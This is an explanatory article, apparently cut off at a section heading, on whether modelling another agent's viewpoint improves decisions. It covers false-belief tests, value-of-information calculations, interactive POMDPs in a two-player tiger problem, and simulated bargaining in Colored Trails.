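# Perspective-taking in AI agents: does modelling another agent's viewpoint improve decisions under uncertainty?

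## What perspective-taking is and how to measure its value

Perspective-taking means working out how a situation looks to another agent, given what that agent can see, knows and wants, and using this to predict what it will do. An agent is anything that chooses actions, such as a person, a robot, a card-playing program or a language model that books meetings. Perspective-taking is one use of theory of mind, the ability to attribute beliefs, goals and intentions to others. Psychologists have studied theory of mind in children for decades, and designers of artificial agents took it up because such agents often have to act before they know what others know, want or will do.

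Lenaerts, Saponara and colleagues (2026) point out in *Theory of Mind and Optimistic Beliefs Emerge in a Sequential Dilemma* that nobody yet understands which conditions lead agents to acquire theory of mind and prefer it, though people often assume that modelling another agent helps.

In an everyday example, Ana has arranged to meet her colleague Ben outside a museum with an east door and a west door. They usually meet at the east door, but on her way Ana reads that it is closed for repairs that day. Ben is on a train with no signal and cannot have seen the notice. He will go to the east door, at least at first, so Ana should go there too if she wants to find him. If she assumed he knew about the closure, she would go to the west door and might miss him.

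### Three ways of predicting another agent

Ana's agent model is whatever she uses to predict Ben, whether or not it represents his beliefs. The simplest kind is a tally. If Ben came to the east door for nine of their last ten meetings, she predicts east without considering what he believes. Tallies take little computation and are hard to outperform in familiar conditions, but they help little when conditions change in ways the record does not cover. A richer model should be more useful for extrapolation, which is prediction in situations the agent has never observed.

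Ana can instead simulate Ben by imagining herself in his position and asking what she would do. Simulation theory is the view that people understand one another this way. *Think Twice* (Wilf, Lee and colleagues, 2023) turned this into a procedure for language models. One prompt asks which events in a story a character knows about, and a separate prompt then gives the model only those events and asks it a question about the character. Simulation is prone to egocentric projection, which means attributing one's own knowledge or preferences to another agent without evidence. Ana starts from her own knowledge and preferences, so she attributes to Ben any that she fails to remove or replace.

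Or Ana can treat Ben's beliefs and goals as unknown quantities and infer them from his behaviour by Bayes' rule. Ying, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Using Theory of Mind to Arbitrate between Social and Non-social Learning*, write this down for an observer who watches another player cross a grid. For every combination of a goal g and a belief b, the observer works out how probable the player's moves would have been:

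P(g, b | moves) ∝ P(g, b) × P(move 1 | g, b) × P(move 2 | g, b) × …

The probability of a move falls exponentially with the cost of the best plan that starts with it, so bad moves are rare but possible. If they had zero probability, a single bad move would permanently rule out the true hypothesis.

A false-belief test can distinguish these methods. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes the classic one, which Wimmer and Perner published in 1983. Maxi and his mother put chocolate in a blue cupboard, and while he is at the playground she moves it to a green one. Children are then asked where Maxi will look for it. In the original sample, none of the three- to four-year-olds pointed to the blue cupboard, compared with 57% of those aged four to six and 86% of those aged six to nine.

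A tally of Maxi's earlier trips to the kitchen also gives "blue", but without considering what he believes. If Maxi instead watches his mother through the window, the tally still gives "blue", which is now wrong. A careless simulator, who assumes Maxi knows everything the reader knows, answers "green" in both versions and is right only in the window version. A careful simulator is right in both, provided the story makes clear what Maxi saw.

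Often it does not, and then Bayes' rule is the natural tool. Suppose an onlooker thinks there is a 30% chance that Maxi saw the move, and then watches him turn towards the green cupboard. If Maxi would turn that way 90% of the time having seen the move and 10% of the time otherwise, the chance that he saw it rises to 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.07), about 79%. But if the drinking glasses are also in the green cupboard, Maxi would turn the same way if he were thirsty, even if he knew nothing about the chocolate. Behaviour depends on both beliefs and goals, which is why Ying and colleagues infer the two together.

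### Beliefs, best responses and orders of reasoning

From here on, "belief" means a probability distribution over what an agent cannot observe. The onlooker's 79% is one probability in such a distribution. A best response is the action with the highest expected payoff, given a prediction of what others will do.

Agents also differ in how many layers of "she thinks that I think" they reason through. A ToM-0 agent attributes no mental states and can only extrapolate from patterns, as Ana does with her tally. A ToM-1 agent reasons about what the other agent knows and wants. At this level, Ana predicts that Ben will go east because he has not heard about the repairs. A ToM-2 agent also considers that the other agent may be reasoning about it in the same way. If Ben did get a signal and read the notice, he might still go east because he thinks Ana has not heard. To predict that, Ana has to consider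 what Ben thinks she knows.

Level-k reasoning in game theory is closely related to this ladder. A level-k player chooses the best response to players of level k−1. *EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, 2026) builds household tasks around nested statements such as "A knows that B knows that the bowl is on the table", and stops at three nested "knows" because deeper reasoning is hard even for people. Formal planning methods can represent such nested beliefs as explicit probabilities, but this requires extra computation, which the discussion of the tiger problem covers.

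Ana can be uncertain about several different things. She may not know the state of the world, such as whether the west door is open, but she can find out by looking. She may not know what information Ben has, and to work that out she must keep track of who saw or heard what. She may not know his goals (perhaps he wants a coffee first), and his choices are her main evidence about them. She may also not know how deeply he reasons, which is probably the hardest to work out because people who reason to different depths often do the same thing.

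A model can be good at one of these and poor at the next. In *From Belief Inference to Task Action*, Yin, Guo and colleagues (2026) had language models read a record of two agents moving about a house. The small model Qwen3.5-4B correctly answered 93.1% of the items about the actual state of the house, but only 33.8% of those about what evidence each agent had obtained. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 99.4% on both.

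### What a prediction is worth

A prediction has value to the extent that it leads to a better choice. With u for the payoff and a for the agent's action, the value of an agent model is

E[max over a of E(u | a, prediction)] − max over a of E(u | a).

The first term is the average payoff from the best response to each prediction the model might produce, weighted by how often that prediction occurs. The second term is the highest average payoff the agent can get from a single action chosen without the prediction.

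In the museum example without the repairs, Ben is equally likely to be at either door. Finding him is worth 10 to Ana, missing him 0, and staying at home 6. Without a prediction, going out has an expected payoff of 5, so she stays at home. A prediction that is right 80% of the time raises the expected payoff of going out to 8, which is 2 more than staying at home, so the prediction is worth 2. A prediction that is right 55% of the time is better than a coin toss, but it raises the payoff only to 5.5. She should still stay at home, so the prediction is worth nothing, and if she acts on it anyway, she loses 0.5 on average compared with staying at home. The break-even accuracy p satisfies 10p = 6, so it is 60%.

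| Accuracy of the prediction | Payoff if Ana always follows it | Payoff if she uses it well | Value of the prediction | Gain or loss from always following it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 6 | 0 | −1 |
| 55% | 5.5 | 6 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 60% | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| 80% | 8 | 8 | 2 | 2 |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 4 | 4 |

The break-even point depends on the decision, not the predictor. If staying at home were worth only 4, Ana would go out with or without a prediction, and the 55% prediction would be worth 0.5. If staying at home were worth 9, even the 80% prediction would be useless.

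Models with the same average accuracy can also differ in their value to a decision-maker. Suppose Ben happens to mention where he is on one day in ten. A model that uses this information is always right on those days and guesses on the other nine, so its accuracy is 55%, the same as before. If Ana can tell the two kinds of day apart, she goes out on the sure days and stays at home on the rest, for an average of 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 6 = 6.4. This is 0.4 more than she gets by always staying at home, whereas the earlier model with 55% accuracy added nothing. A model that indicates when it is guessing may therefore be better for a decision-maker than a somewhat more accurate one that does not.

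### Why knowing more can hurt

The value in the formula is never negative. For any prediction, Ana's best response does at least as well as the action she would have chosen without it, so her average payoff across predictions cannot be lower either. Hogeboom-Burr and Yüksel (2020) explain in *Comparison of Information Structures for Zero-Sum Games* that a lone decider can always ignore what she learns. In the 1950s, the statistician David Blackwell proved the general result, stated in *Multi-agent decision making* (2026), that adding noise to a signal can never raise a Bayesian agent's expected payoff, whatever the decision.

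This reasoning holds everything else fixed, including what other people do, so it can fail once they react to what an agent knows. Hogeboom-Burr and Yüksel give the example of a card game from *Positive value of information in games* (Bassan, Gossner and colleagues, 2003). A card is red or black with equal probability. One player guesses the colour aloud, then the other guesses. If they agree, each gets $2. If they differ, whoever is right gets $6 and the other gets nothing. When neither has seen the card, the second player does best to contradict the first, and each expects $3. When both have seen it, both name the true colour and get $2 each, so the better information leaves each of them a dollar worse off.

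When only the first player looks, his payoff depends on whether the second player knows that he looked. If he looks in secret, he names the right colour, she contradicts him as usual, and he collects $6. If she knows he looked, she copies him and he gets only $2, even though his own knowledge is the same.

*Value of information in noncooperative games* (Bertschinger, Wolpert and colleagues, 2014) describes the same effect between two competing manufacturers. If the price is 12 minus total output and production costs nothing, manufacturers who choose their output at the same time each make 4 units and earn 16. If one can see the other's choice before choosing, the leader makes 6 units, knowing that the follower's best response is to make only 3. The leader then earns 18 and the better-informed follower earns 9. In one game from *Simultaneous games with purchase of randomly supplied perfect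 information* (2020), a player can buy chances to see the opponent's move. A little of this information helps the player, but past a threshold it hurts, because the opponent switches to a safer strategy.

Modelling a rival can still be a good idea. Hogeboom-Burr and Yüksel prove that more information cannot hurt a player in a zero-sum game, where one side's gain is the other's loss, and Bassan and colleagues identify a class of games in which more information benefits everyone. The danger is mostly in games where interests partly conflict and the other side can adjust.

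### Costs and overconfidence

Applying a theory of information to perspective-taking is odd, because Ana gets no new data by putting herself in Ben's position. Everything she concludes about him follows from things she already knew, and an ideal reasoner would have drawn those conclusions instantly and without effort. They are useful to a real agent because it has not drawn them yet, though it may draw them badly.

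The effort that perspective-taking requires reduces its net value. If working out the 80% prediction delays Ana so long that she loses 2.5, she is better off not starting. In Ying and colleagues' model, the observer makes this comparison at each step. It estimates the loss from acting now on what it already believes, and the loss from watching another player for a while before acting, averaged over everything that player might want and believe. It watches only if the second loss is smaller.

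More reasoning does not guarantee a better prediction. Van Duijn and colleagues discuss work by Gong and others, who found that language models of the o3 and o4-mini generation tended to answer theory-of-mind questions less accurately as their chains of reasoning grew longer. The cause is still unclear.

Overconfidence does more damage, because Blackwell's guarantee covers only an agent that knows how noisy its signal is. If Ana mistakes a 55% prediction for an 80% one, she expects 8 but gets 5.5 on average, less than the 6 she would have had at home. People seem prone to this mistake. In *Perspective mistaking*, Eyal, Steffel and Epley report 25 experiments in which instructing people to adopt another person's perspective did not make them better at judging that person's mind. According to Nautilus, they concluded that the instruction, if anything, lowered accuracy while raising confidence.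 In the museum example, Ana's accuracy would fall towards the 60% break-even point while she felt further above it. The result may not carry over to software, but it means we can't presume that trying to see the other's side is at worst harmless.

### From a correct answer to a better decision

Many tests of theory of mind in language models use only the question about Maxi. Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that such tests measure the wrong thing. Their term "literal theory of mind" covers predicting another agent's behaviour and correctly reporting its beliefs when asked. Functional theory of mind is choosing one's own actions well given what the other agent believes or does. In people the two usually occur together, so psychologists could test one and assume the other.

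Riemer and colleagues had models from the Llama 2 generation play rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that made the same move a hundred times running. The models forecast that move correctly more than nine times in ten. Most of them nevertheless went on choosing rock, paper and scissors about equally often. (The measure of what this cost them, regret, belongs with repeated games.)

Van Duijn and colleagues list three candidate explanations for such a gap. The model may lack the ability, have it but not use it unprompted, or represent the other's belief without that representation affecting its choice of action. It is also unclear what a correct answer reflects. Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026), in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task*, traced how Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct handles false-belief stories. They found components that register a mismatch between a representation and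 the current state of the world. The same components respond to an out-of-date photograph, which involves no one's perspective. This may be a sound way to answer the Maxi question correctly, but it makes a correct answer weak evidence of a capacity specific to other minds.

To learn whether modelling another agent improves decisions, researchers change or remove that model and see how the decisions change. An ablation removes one component of a system to see what it contributed, but it is hard to remove only that component. *SOTOPIA-TOM* (YS, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that had to share some facts at work and keep others private. Prompting GPT-4o to track the other agents' beliefs raised its overall score from 15% to 40%. But the baseline prompt included no structured reasoning, so some of the gain may have come from adding structure rather than from modelling others. A fairer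 comparison is with a prompt that took the agent step by step through its own goals and possible leaks without asking it to model anyone else. Belief tracking had the highest overall score of the four prompting methods, including this one, on five of the six models.

Ying and colleagues removed the components of their model one at a time and compared each version with people playing the game. In the simplest of their four experiments, the full model's predictions of how long people would watch the other player had a correlation of 0.94 with how long they actually watched. The correlation was 0.66 for the version that didn't reason about minds. It was 0.06 for the version that reasoned about minds but didn't weigh how efficient each action was, because this version kept watching when walking over to look was more efficient. These correlations measure how closely each version resembled people,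 so they don't show how much each component helps a player win points.

In an oracle condition, the experimenter gives the agent the other's true beliefs or knowledge. The result indicates the most that a perfect model of the other could add for that agent. In the museum example that maximum is 4, so an 80% prediction captures half of the possible gain. Wilf and colleagues had people write out what each character in a story knew and gave that to GPT-3.5 Turbo. Its accuracy on one set of false-belief questions was 96%, up from 81% when it worked out for itself what each character knew. Most of the errors it made on its own therefore came from misjudging who knew what.

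The performance a model can reach with perfect perspective-taking can be much lower when the task is to act. Yin and colleagues gave models the correct beliefs of their partners in a household task. Qwen3.5-27B went from 22 successes in 40 episodes to 30, which leaves ten failures that a better model of its partners' beliefs would not have prevented. Qwen3.5-9B went from two successes to one, though it could answer almost every isolated question about where a partner would look. In most episodes it explored at length and never assigned anyone a job. In a scheduling task, Claude Opus 5.5 worked out all 455 sets of beliefs correctly but produced the best available plan in only 67.9% of cases. With 40 episodes and no repeat runs, the smaller differences are weak evidence, but chance is unlikely to explain the overall pattern.

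Giving every agent all the facts is different from an oracle condition, though the two are easy to confuse. Juneja and colleagues give agents all the facts to screen their tasks, and discard any that agents still fail. This confirms that the remaining tasks are physically feasible, but it does not measure how well a perfect modeller would do, since with nothing hidden there is little left to model. On the harder half of the remaining tasks, none of seven leading models solved any task in all three attempts, while they correctly answered 45% of the direct questions about their partners' knowledge.

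A model can also succeed without taking anyone's perspective. In the scheduling task, Yin and colleagues found that a plan based only on the true facts, regardless of what anyone believed, was also the best plan from each person's point of view in 466 of 485 cases. Only the other 19 cases could test whether a model had taken anyone's perspective. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview got all 19 right, Claude Opus 5.5 got 10, and the two smallest Qwen models got none.

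## The tiger problem with a second listener

Ana's choice at the museum was a single decision. The tiger problem, a standard exercise in planning under uncertainty, involves a series of decisions and lets the agent give up some reward for better information. A tiger is behind one of two doors and gold is behind the other. In each round the agent can open a door or listen for a growl, which comes from the tiger's side 85% of the time. Finding the gold earns 10 points, meeting the tiger loses 100, and listening loses 1. Once a door opens, the tiger moves to a random door and the game continues.

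*Planning and Acting in Partially Observable Stochastic Domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) works out how a lone player should behave. Before any growl, the player's belief that the tiger is on the left is 0.5, and opening either door is worth (10 − 100) / 2 = −45. One growl from the left raises the belief to 0.85. Opening the right-hand door is then worth 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5, still worse than the −1 for listening again. A second growl from the left raises the belief to 0.7225 / (0.7225 + 0.0225), about 0.97, and opening that door is now worth about +6.7. Two growls from opposite sides cancel out.

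With one move left, the player should open a door only if it is more than 90% sure which side the tiger is on. In a long game, the best rule is to listen until it has heard two more growls from one side than from the other. If growls were only 65% accurate, the difference would have to be five.

### What a creak means

Now suppose Ben is playing too. *Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs* (Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz, 2014) sets out this two-player version in full. Ana and Ben choose at the same moment in each round, and if either opens a door, the tiger moves to a random door. A player who listens hears a growl from the tiger's current position, again 85% accurate, and also gets a hint about what the other player did. If Ben opens the right-hand door, Ana hears a creak from the right 90% of the time. If he listens, she hears silence 90% of the time. In each case,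 the two wrong signals each occur 5% of the time.

Ben can't take Ana's gold, and her payoff in a round does not depend on what he does in it. He affects her only by moving the tiger, after which the growls she has already heard no longer help her locate it.

Say Ana has heard one growl from the left. She listens again and hears a second growl from the left and a creak from the right. Without the creak, she would be 97% sure the tiger is behind the left-hand door and would open the right-hand one. How much the creak should worry her depends on what Ben knew when he acted.

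If Ben started when Ana did and follows the lone player's rule, he had heard only one growl before the creak, so he must have listened. The creak was a false alarm, Ana's belief is still 0.97, and she should open the door. She should do it now because Ben has since heard a second growl. His two growls agree 74.5% of the time, and if they do, he will open a door in the next round.

If Ben started one round before her, he had already heard two growls when he chose. Given her belief of 0.85, Ana works out that he had a 61.75% chance of opening the right-hand door, a 12.75% chance of opening the left-hand one and a 25.5% chance of listening. She multiplies each of these by the probability of the creak and the growl she heard:

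- he opened right: 0.6175 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.278
- he opened left: 0.1275 × 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.003
- he listened: 0.255 × 0.05 × 0.745 = 0.009

The chance that he was listening is only about 3%. The tiger has almost certainly moved, so only the latest growl counts, and Ana's belief is back to about 0.85.

An agent that treats Ben as random noise still hears creaks, but it interprets them the same way whatever Ben knows. The table shows what happens if Ana assumes he opens each door with a fixed probability.

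| What Ana assumes about Ben | Chance that he opened a door, before the creak | Her belief that the tiger is on the left | Value of opening the right-hand door |
|---|---|---|---|
| He has heard one growl | 0% | 0.97 | +6.7 |
| He has heard two growls | 74.5% | 0.85 | −6.1 |
| Noise, 10% for each door | 20% | 0.90 | −1.4 |
| Noise, 5% for each door | 10% | 0.92 | +1.2 |

With 10% noise for each door, Ana listens again in both situations. That is a mistake if Ben has heard only one growl, because she passes up a good bet and he will probably move the tiger while she waits. With 5% noise, she opens the door in both situations. If Ben has heard two growls, she then loses 6.1 on average, although she expects to gain 1.2. No fixed noise level leads to the right choice in both situations, because the growl and the creak are the same in each and only Ben's knowledge differs.

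### Interactive POMDPs

The lone player's problem is a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. It consists of states that the agent cannot see directly, actions, the probabilities that each action changes the state, the probabilities of each observation, and rewards. *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* (Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi, 2005) extended this to several agents by adding models of the other agents to the state. In this interactive POMDP, or I-POMDP, Ana has a belief over pairs (s, m), where s is the tiger's position and m is a model of Ben.

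Some of these models are "intentional", meaning they represent Ben as having beliefs and preferences and choosing rationally. Others are "subintentional" and map past events to his next action, like Ana's tally of Ben's visits to the east door. Ana can consider both kinds at once and use the evidence to choose between them.

After each round she updates her belief. With a for actions, o for observations, and A and B for the two players, the rule is

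b′(s′, m′) ∝ Σ b(s, m) × P(aB | m) × T(s′ | s, aA, aB) × OA(oA | s′, aA, aB) × OB(oB | s′, aA, aB)

Here T is the probability that the tiger ends up at s′, and OA and OB are the probabilities of what each player hears. The sum runs over every earlier pair (s, m), every action Ben might have taken, and every observation that would have turned m into m′. Ana uses each model to predict what Ben did, works out how their two actions changed the world, and checks the result against what she heard. A lone player does much the same, but does not have to predict Ben's action or use the last factor, which covers what Ben heard. Ana never observes that, so she has to imagine it and work out how it would change his belief.

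Suppose both start at 0.5, both listen, and Ana hears a growl from the left and no creak. Her belief now covers four possibilities:

| Tiger | Ben heard | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Left | Left | 0.7225 |
| Left | Right | 0.1275 |
| Right | Right | 0.1275 |
| Right | Left | 0.0225 |

The first two rows add up to her 0.85 belief that the tiger is on the left. The first and last rows add up to a 74.5% chance that Ben also thinks the tiger is probably on the left. She needs the second figure to predict which door he might open later.

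If Ben is modelling Ana in the same way, the models nest without end, so Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi stop at a finite level. At level 0, which corresponds to ToM-0, the agent has beliefs only about the physical world and treats everyone else as noise. At each higher level, the agent also has beliefs about models of the others from the level below.

### How much the model adds

Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi compared a level-1 player with one that treated the other player as noise, with a 10% chance of opening each door and an 80% chance of listening. This is a reasonable guess for the last move, when a lone player opens a door only if it is more than 90% sure that the tiger is behind the other one. An observer who considers all the player's possible beliefs equally likely would predict the same percentages.

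With one move left, both players could expect the same payoff, since the other player's last move can't affect them. With two or three moves left, the level-1 player could expect more. Part of the reason is that a player with more moves left has more reason to listen. Kaelbling and colleagues' lone player never opens a door with two moves left, whatever it believes, so the noise model's fixed 20% chance of opening is too high in the early rounds. In one position, the level-1 player predicted a 96.6% chance that the other would listen, while the noise model assumed 80%.

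Even the level-1 player could expect a lower reward than someone playing alone, because predicting when the tiger will move is useful but doesn't prevent the move.

These figures were calculated without a real opponent. They give the payoff a player can expect if its model of the other player is correct, so they show the value of a correct model in this game but not what happens when the model is wrong.

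### Costs and missing hypotheses

The computation grows exponentially with the number of levels of nesting. If Ana considers M models at each level, then according to Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi she has to solve on the order of M to the power l POMDPs for l levels. With ten models per level, that is about ten POMDPs at level 1 and a thousand at level 3. Solving even one POMDP exactly over a fixed number of rounds is PSPACE-hard, which means that nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. With no limit on the number of rounds, the problem can be undecidable, which means that no algorithm solves every case.

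Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz sped up the belief update with a particle filter, which replaces the full distribution with a sample of concrete hypotheses such as "tiger on the left, Ben's belief 0.85". With 500 hypotheses, one update in the tiger problem took 0.148 seconds at level 1, compared with 21.65 seconds for a method that checks a regular grid of possibilities. At level 2, the particle filter took 2 minutes 23 seconds and the grid method almost 35 minutes. The computers were old, so the ratio between levels is more informative than the times themselves. Even in this two-door game, moving from level 1 to level 2 made the particle filter's update nearly a thousand times slower.

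Another difficulty is that someone has to decide what a level-0 agent does, and every higher level depends on that choice. In *A Computable Game-Theoretic Framework for Multi-Agent Theory of Mind* (2025), Zhu, Pan and colleagues let the level-0 agent follow a simple rule or act at random. Suppose Ana thinks Ben picks one of his three actions at random. After her second growl and the creak, her belief would be 0.86 and opening would be worth −5.5, even if Ben had really heard only one growl and she should open the door.

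It may also be that none of Ana's models matches Ben. If she has ruled out that Ben opens doors after one growl, she has to treat every early creak as a false alarm. Three false alarms in a row would happen one time in a thousand if he were listening, but she has no other explanation.

Finite nesting guarantees some gaps of this kind. If Ana and Ben both reason at level 1, each wrongly takes the other for a level-0 player. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi acknowledge that their agents may play badly against more sophisticated ones, a weakness that a deceiver can exploit. Experiments such as those with simulated bargainers can test how much an extra level helps in practice.

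In game theory, agents' beliefs contain a "grain of truth" if each agent gives some probability to the others' true strategies. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) recounts a 1993 result by Kalai and Lehrer: in an infinitely repeated game, Bayesian players who meet this requirement end up close to a Nash equilibrium, where nobody can gain by changing strategy alone. The requirement is hard to meet. Once Ana has a list of strategies that Ben might use, her own best response may not be on it. If Ben reasons as she does, his strategy may be missing from her list too, and adding it changes the best responses.

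Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, constructed a class of strategies that avoids this problem. It contains every computable strategy and also the best responses of Bayesian agents who reason about the class. In an unknown environment, such agents may still never learn to act well. Agents do approach equilibrium if they use Thompson sampling, which means picking a hypothesis at random according to its probability and acting as if it were true. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) proves that suitable strategies exist for every computable multiplayer game and are "limit-computable", meaning that a program can approximate them with guesses that eventually settle on the right answer. Nobody can tell when the guesses have settled, so the result is hard to use for an agent that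 has to decide whether to open a door.

### Approximate solvers

Ana can save work by ignoring differences between models of Ben that don't affect his behaviour. On the last move, a lone Ben listens whether his belief is 0.2 or 0.8, so Ana doesn't need to tell these apart for that move. Prashant Doshi and colleagues group models that are likely to lead to the same behaviour and keep a few representatives of each group.

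Another is to plan only for situations that are likely to come up. *Towards Scalable and Robust Decision Making in Partially Observable, Multi-Agent Systems* (Schwartz, 2023) describes a planner that builds a search tree for each level of reasoning and concentrates on the branches that matter for the agent's current belief. It found much better plans than I-POMDP Lite, one of the fastest earlier solvers, and was in some cases more than 50 times faster. It also handled a problem with over 88,000 states, though it assumes that the other agent reasons at one specific level. Schwartz's second planner handled about 10^14 states, but only by giving up nested reasoning for a much simpler model of the other agents, in which it chooses among a fixed set of known behaviours.

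Large groups need a different shortcut. The planner in *Scalable Decision-Theoretic Planning in Open and Typed Multiagent Systems* (Eck, Shah and colleagues, 2019) counts how many agents of each type take each action and ignores which individuals they are. In simulations of firefighters deciding which wildfires to fight, this still left between 15,256 and 9,662,576 combinations, depending on the scenario. An older solver given ten agents had produced no usable plan after almost a week.

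Zhu and colleagues simplify the question of depth by assuming that levels of reasoning in a population follow a Poisson distribution. They revise its average as they watch people play. If the prior average is 1, with the weight of two observations, and an opponent then plays at levels 1, 2 and 2, the estimate rises to (2 + 5) / (2 + 3) = 1.4. They report no experiments, and the method requires the level behind each observed move, which often can't be determined from the move alone.

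A trained neural network can avoid the explicit calculation. *NestRL* (Biswas, Kalwar and colleagues, 2026) used a version of the cooking game Overcooked in which two players must settle on one of three recipes without talking. The researchers trained level-1 agents with partners that followed fixed strategies, then froze those agents and trained a level-2 agent with them. The level-1 agents had learned to wait and see what their partner was making, so the level-2 agent learned to go first. It committed to a recipe before its partner in 79.6% of episodes.

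With adaptive partners it had not encountered before, the level-2 agent succeeded 82% of the time, compared with 63% for the same architecture trained only with fixed partners. In a study with 25 people, it completed 79.6% of episodes, compared with 52.0% for PACE, a rival system. That comparison somewhat favours NestRL because PACE was tested without nested training, which raised PACE's success rate from 56% to 83% in simulation.

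Nested training improved all six architectures that Biswas and colleagues tried. One, which has no component for modelling its partner, went from 53% to 87% and finished ahead of NestRL's own architecture. In this game, practising with partners that adapt seems to have helped more than having a built-in model of them.

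## Bargaining on boards that change

The tiger problem has the same two doors and the same prizes in every round, but in bargaining, what each side has and needs can differ with every deal. If perspective-taking helps with extrapolation, its advantage over a tally should grow as situations become less familiar. De Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij (2022) tested this in *Higher-order theory of mind is especially useful in unpredictable negotiations*. Their simulated bargainers played the same game in three environments, ranging from one where nothing changed to one where everything did. Bargainers using first-order reasoning scored 2 points more than those using a tally in the fixed environment and 22 points more in the most changeable one.

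### The game

Grosz, Kraus and colleagues introduced Colored Trails as a test bed for studying how people and computer agents make decisions in groups. In the 2022 version, three players start at the centre of a 5 by 5 board whose tiles come in five colours. Each player has four coloured chips and a goal tile three or four steps away. To step onto a tile, a player hands in a chip of its colour. Reaching the goal earns 50 points, and a player who falls short loses 10 points for each remaining step. Each unused chip is worth 5 points.

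Few players hold the chips they need, so they trade. Two players act as proposers, and each offers the third, the responder, a swap of chips. The proposers make their offers at the same time, and the responder accepts one or neither. Everyone can see the board, the chips and all three goals, and only the other players' reasoning is hidden.

Say Ana and Ben are the proposers and Carla is the responder. In one of the paper's examples, Ana's chips take her only one step. She would end three steps short with three spare chips, for a score of −30 + 15 = −15. Carla would end two steps short with three spare chips, for −5. Ana offers to swap her whole set for Carla's. Ana would then reach her goal with no chips left over (50 points), and Carla would reach hers with one left over (55). Ben offers Carla two black chips for a white and a purple one, which would give him 55 points and Carla 50. Carla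 gains 60 from Ana's offer and 55 from Ben's, so she accepts Ana's, and Ben gains nothing.

### How each proposer chooses

On another of the paper's boards, Ana and Ben use different orders of reasoning. The table lists some of the offers they consider.

| Proposer | Own gain if Carla accepts | Carla's gain | Chance of acceptance, as the proposer sees it | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, ToM-0 | 70 | −10 | 12.3% | 8.61 |
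| Ana, ToM-0 | 70 | 55 | 12.3% | 8.61 |
| Ana, ToM-0 | 70 | 0 | 11.7% | 8.19 |
| Ana, ToM-0 | 65 | 60 | 12.0% | 7.80 |
| Ben, ToM-1 | 75 | 55 | 75% | 56.25 |
| Ben, ToM-1 | 70 | 60 | 100% | 70 |
| Ana, ToM-2 | 65 | 60 | 50% | 32.50 |
| Ana, ToM-2 | 5 | 65 | 100% | 5 |

As a ToM-0 agent, Ana relies on her record of which offers Carla has accepted. She multiplies each offer's acceptance rate by what she would gain from it and picks the offer with the highest result. She does not consider what Carla wants, so the offers in the top two rows look equally good to her and she picks one at random. Carla would refuse the one that would lose her 10 points.

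As a ToM-1 agent, Ben puts himself in Ana's position and works out that she will make one of those two offers. If he also offered Carla a gain of 55, she would accept it whenever Ana made the worse offer and half the time when Ana made the better one, or 75% of the time overall. If he gives up 5 points to offer Carla 60, she is certain to accept.

As a ToM-2 agent, Ana expects Ben to do that. If she matches his 60, she has an even chance of winning and an expected gain of 32.5. If she outbids him, she gains only 5, because she has to give up a chip she needs to reach her goal. So she matches him. At ToM-0 she would have lost to Ben every time, so ToM-2 reasoning raises her expected gain from 0 to 32.5. It also halves Ben's, from 70 to 35, while Carla gets 60 either way.

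These figures assume that each proposer fully trusts its highest order of reasoning. But Ben can't see how Ana reasons, and if he gets it wrong he may give away more than he has to. He therefore keeps a confidence c, between 0 and 1, in his first-order prediction, and values each offer at

c × (predicted chance of acceptance × gain) + (1 − c) × (past acceptance rate × gain)

After each game, he takes the value Ana's actual offer would have had for a ToM-0 Ana and divides it by the value of her best offer. He then moves his confidence, c, a tenth of the way towards the result. If she had made the offer in the fourth row, the ratio would be 7.80 / 8.61, or 0.91, and a confidence of 1 would fall to 0.99. Higher-order agents keep a separate confidence for each order, so they can switch to a lower order when a rival turns out to be simpler than they assumed.

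### Fixed boards and new boards

Each run consisted of 1,000 practice games and one final game that counted. De Weerd and colleagues tried every pairing of proposers from ToM-0 to ToM-4 and averaged the results over 5,000 runs. They left out games in which any player could reach its goal without trading.

In the fixed environment, the board, chips and goals stayed the same throughout a run. In the second, only the goals changed from game to game, and in the third, the board and chips changed too. The ToM-0 proposer keeps a separate record for each combination of board, chips and responder's goal, so it can use less of its practice when more of these change. When nothing changes, all 1,000 games are relevant. When only the goals change, the responder's goal is one of twelve tiles, so only about 83 games are relevant to each goal. When the boards change too, there are 5^25 (about 3 × 10^17)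 ways to colour one, so the proposer will almost certainly never see the same board twice. It starts out believing that the responder will accept anything, so on an unfamiliar board it asks for all her chips and offers none, which she always refuses.

Against a ToM-0 rival in the fixed environment, a ToM-0 proposer gained 14.8 points by negotiating and a ToM-1 proposer gained 16.8. The 2-point difference is small compared with the spread of about 25 points between games, but over 5,000 runs it is too large to be chance. When only the goals changed, the ToM-0 proposer gained a little and the ToM-1 proposer's advantage was much larger. When everything changed, the ToM-0 proposer gained nothing and the ToM-1 proposer gained 22.0.

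The advantage therefore grew by 20 points between the two extremes. The collapse of the ToM-0 proposer accounts for 14.8 of those points. The other 5.2 come from the ToM-1 proposer, which did better on new boards than on fixed ones, probably because its ToM-0 rival had also collapsed and was no longer competing for the responder.

When a ToM-1 proposer competes with a ToM-0 rival, the whole 22 points come from considering what the responder wants. The proposer predicts that the responder will refuse any deal that doesn't benefit her, and it also predicts what its rival will offer. On a new board, it correctly expects the rival to demand everything and get nothing, so it asks for as much as it can while leaving the responder slightly better off. A proposer that considered the responder's interests but ignored the rival would make the same offer.

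### Who gains from deeper reasoning

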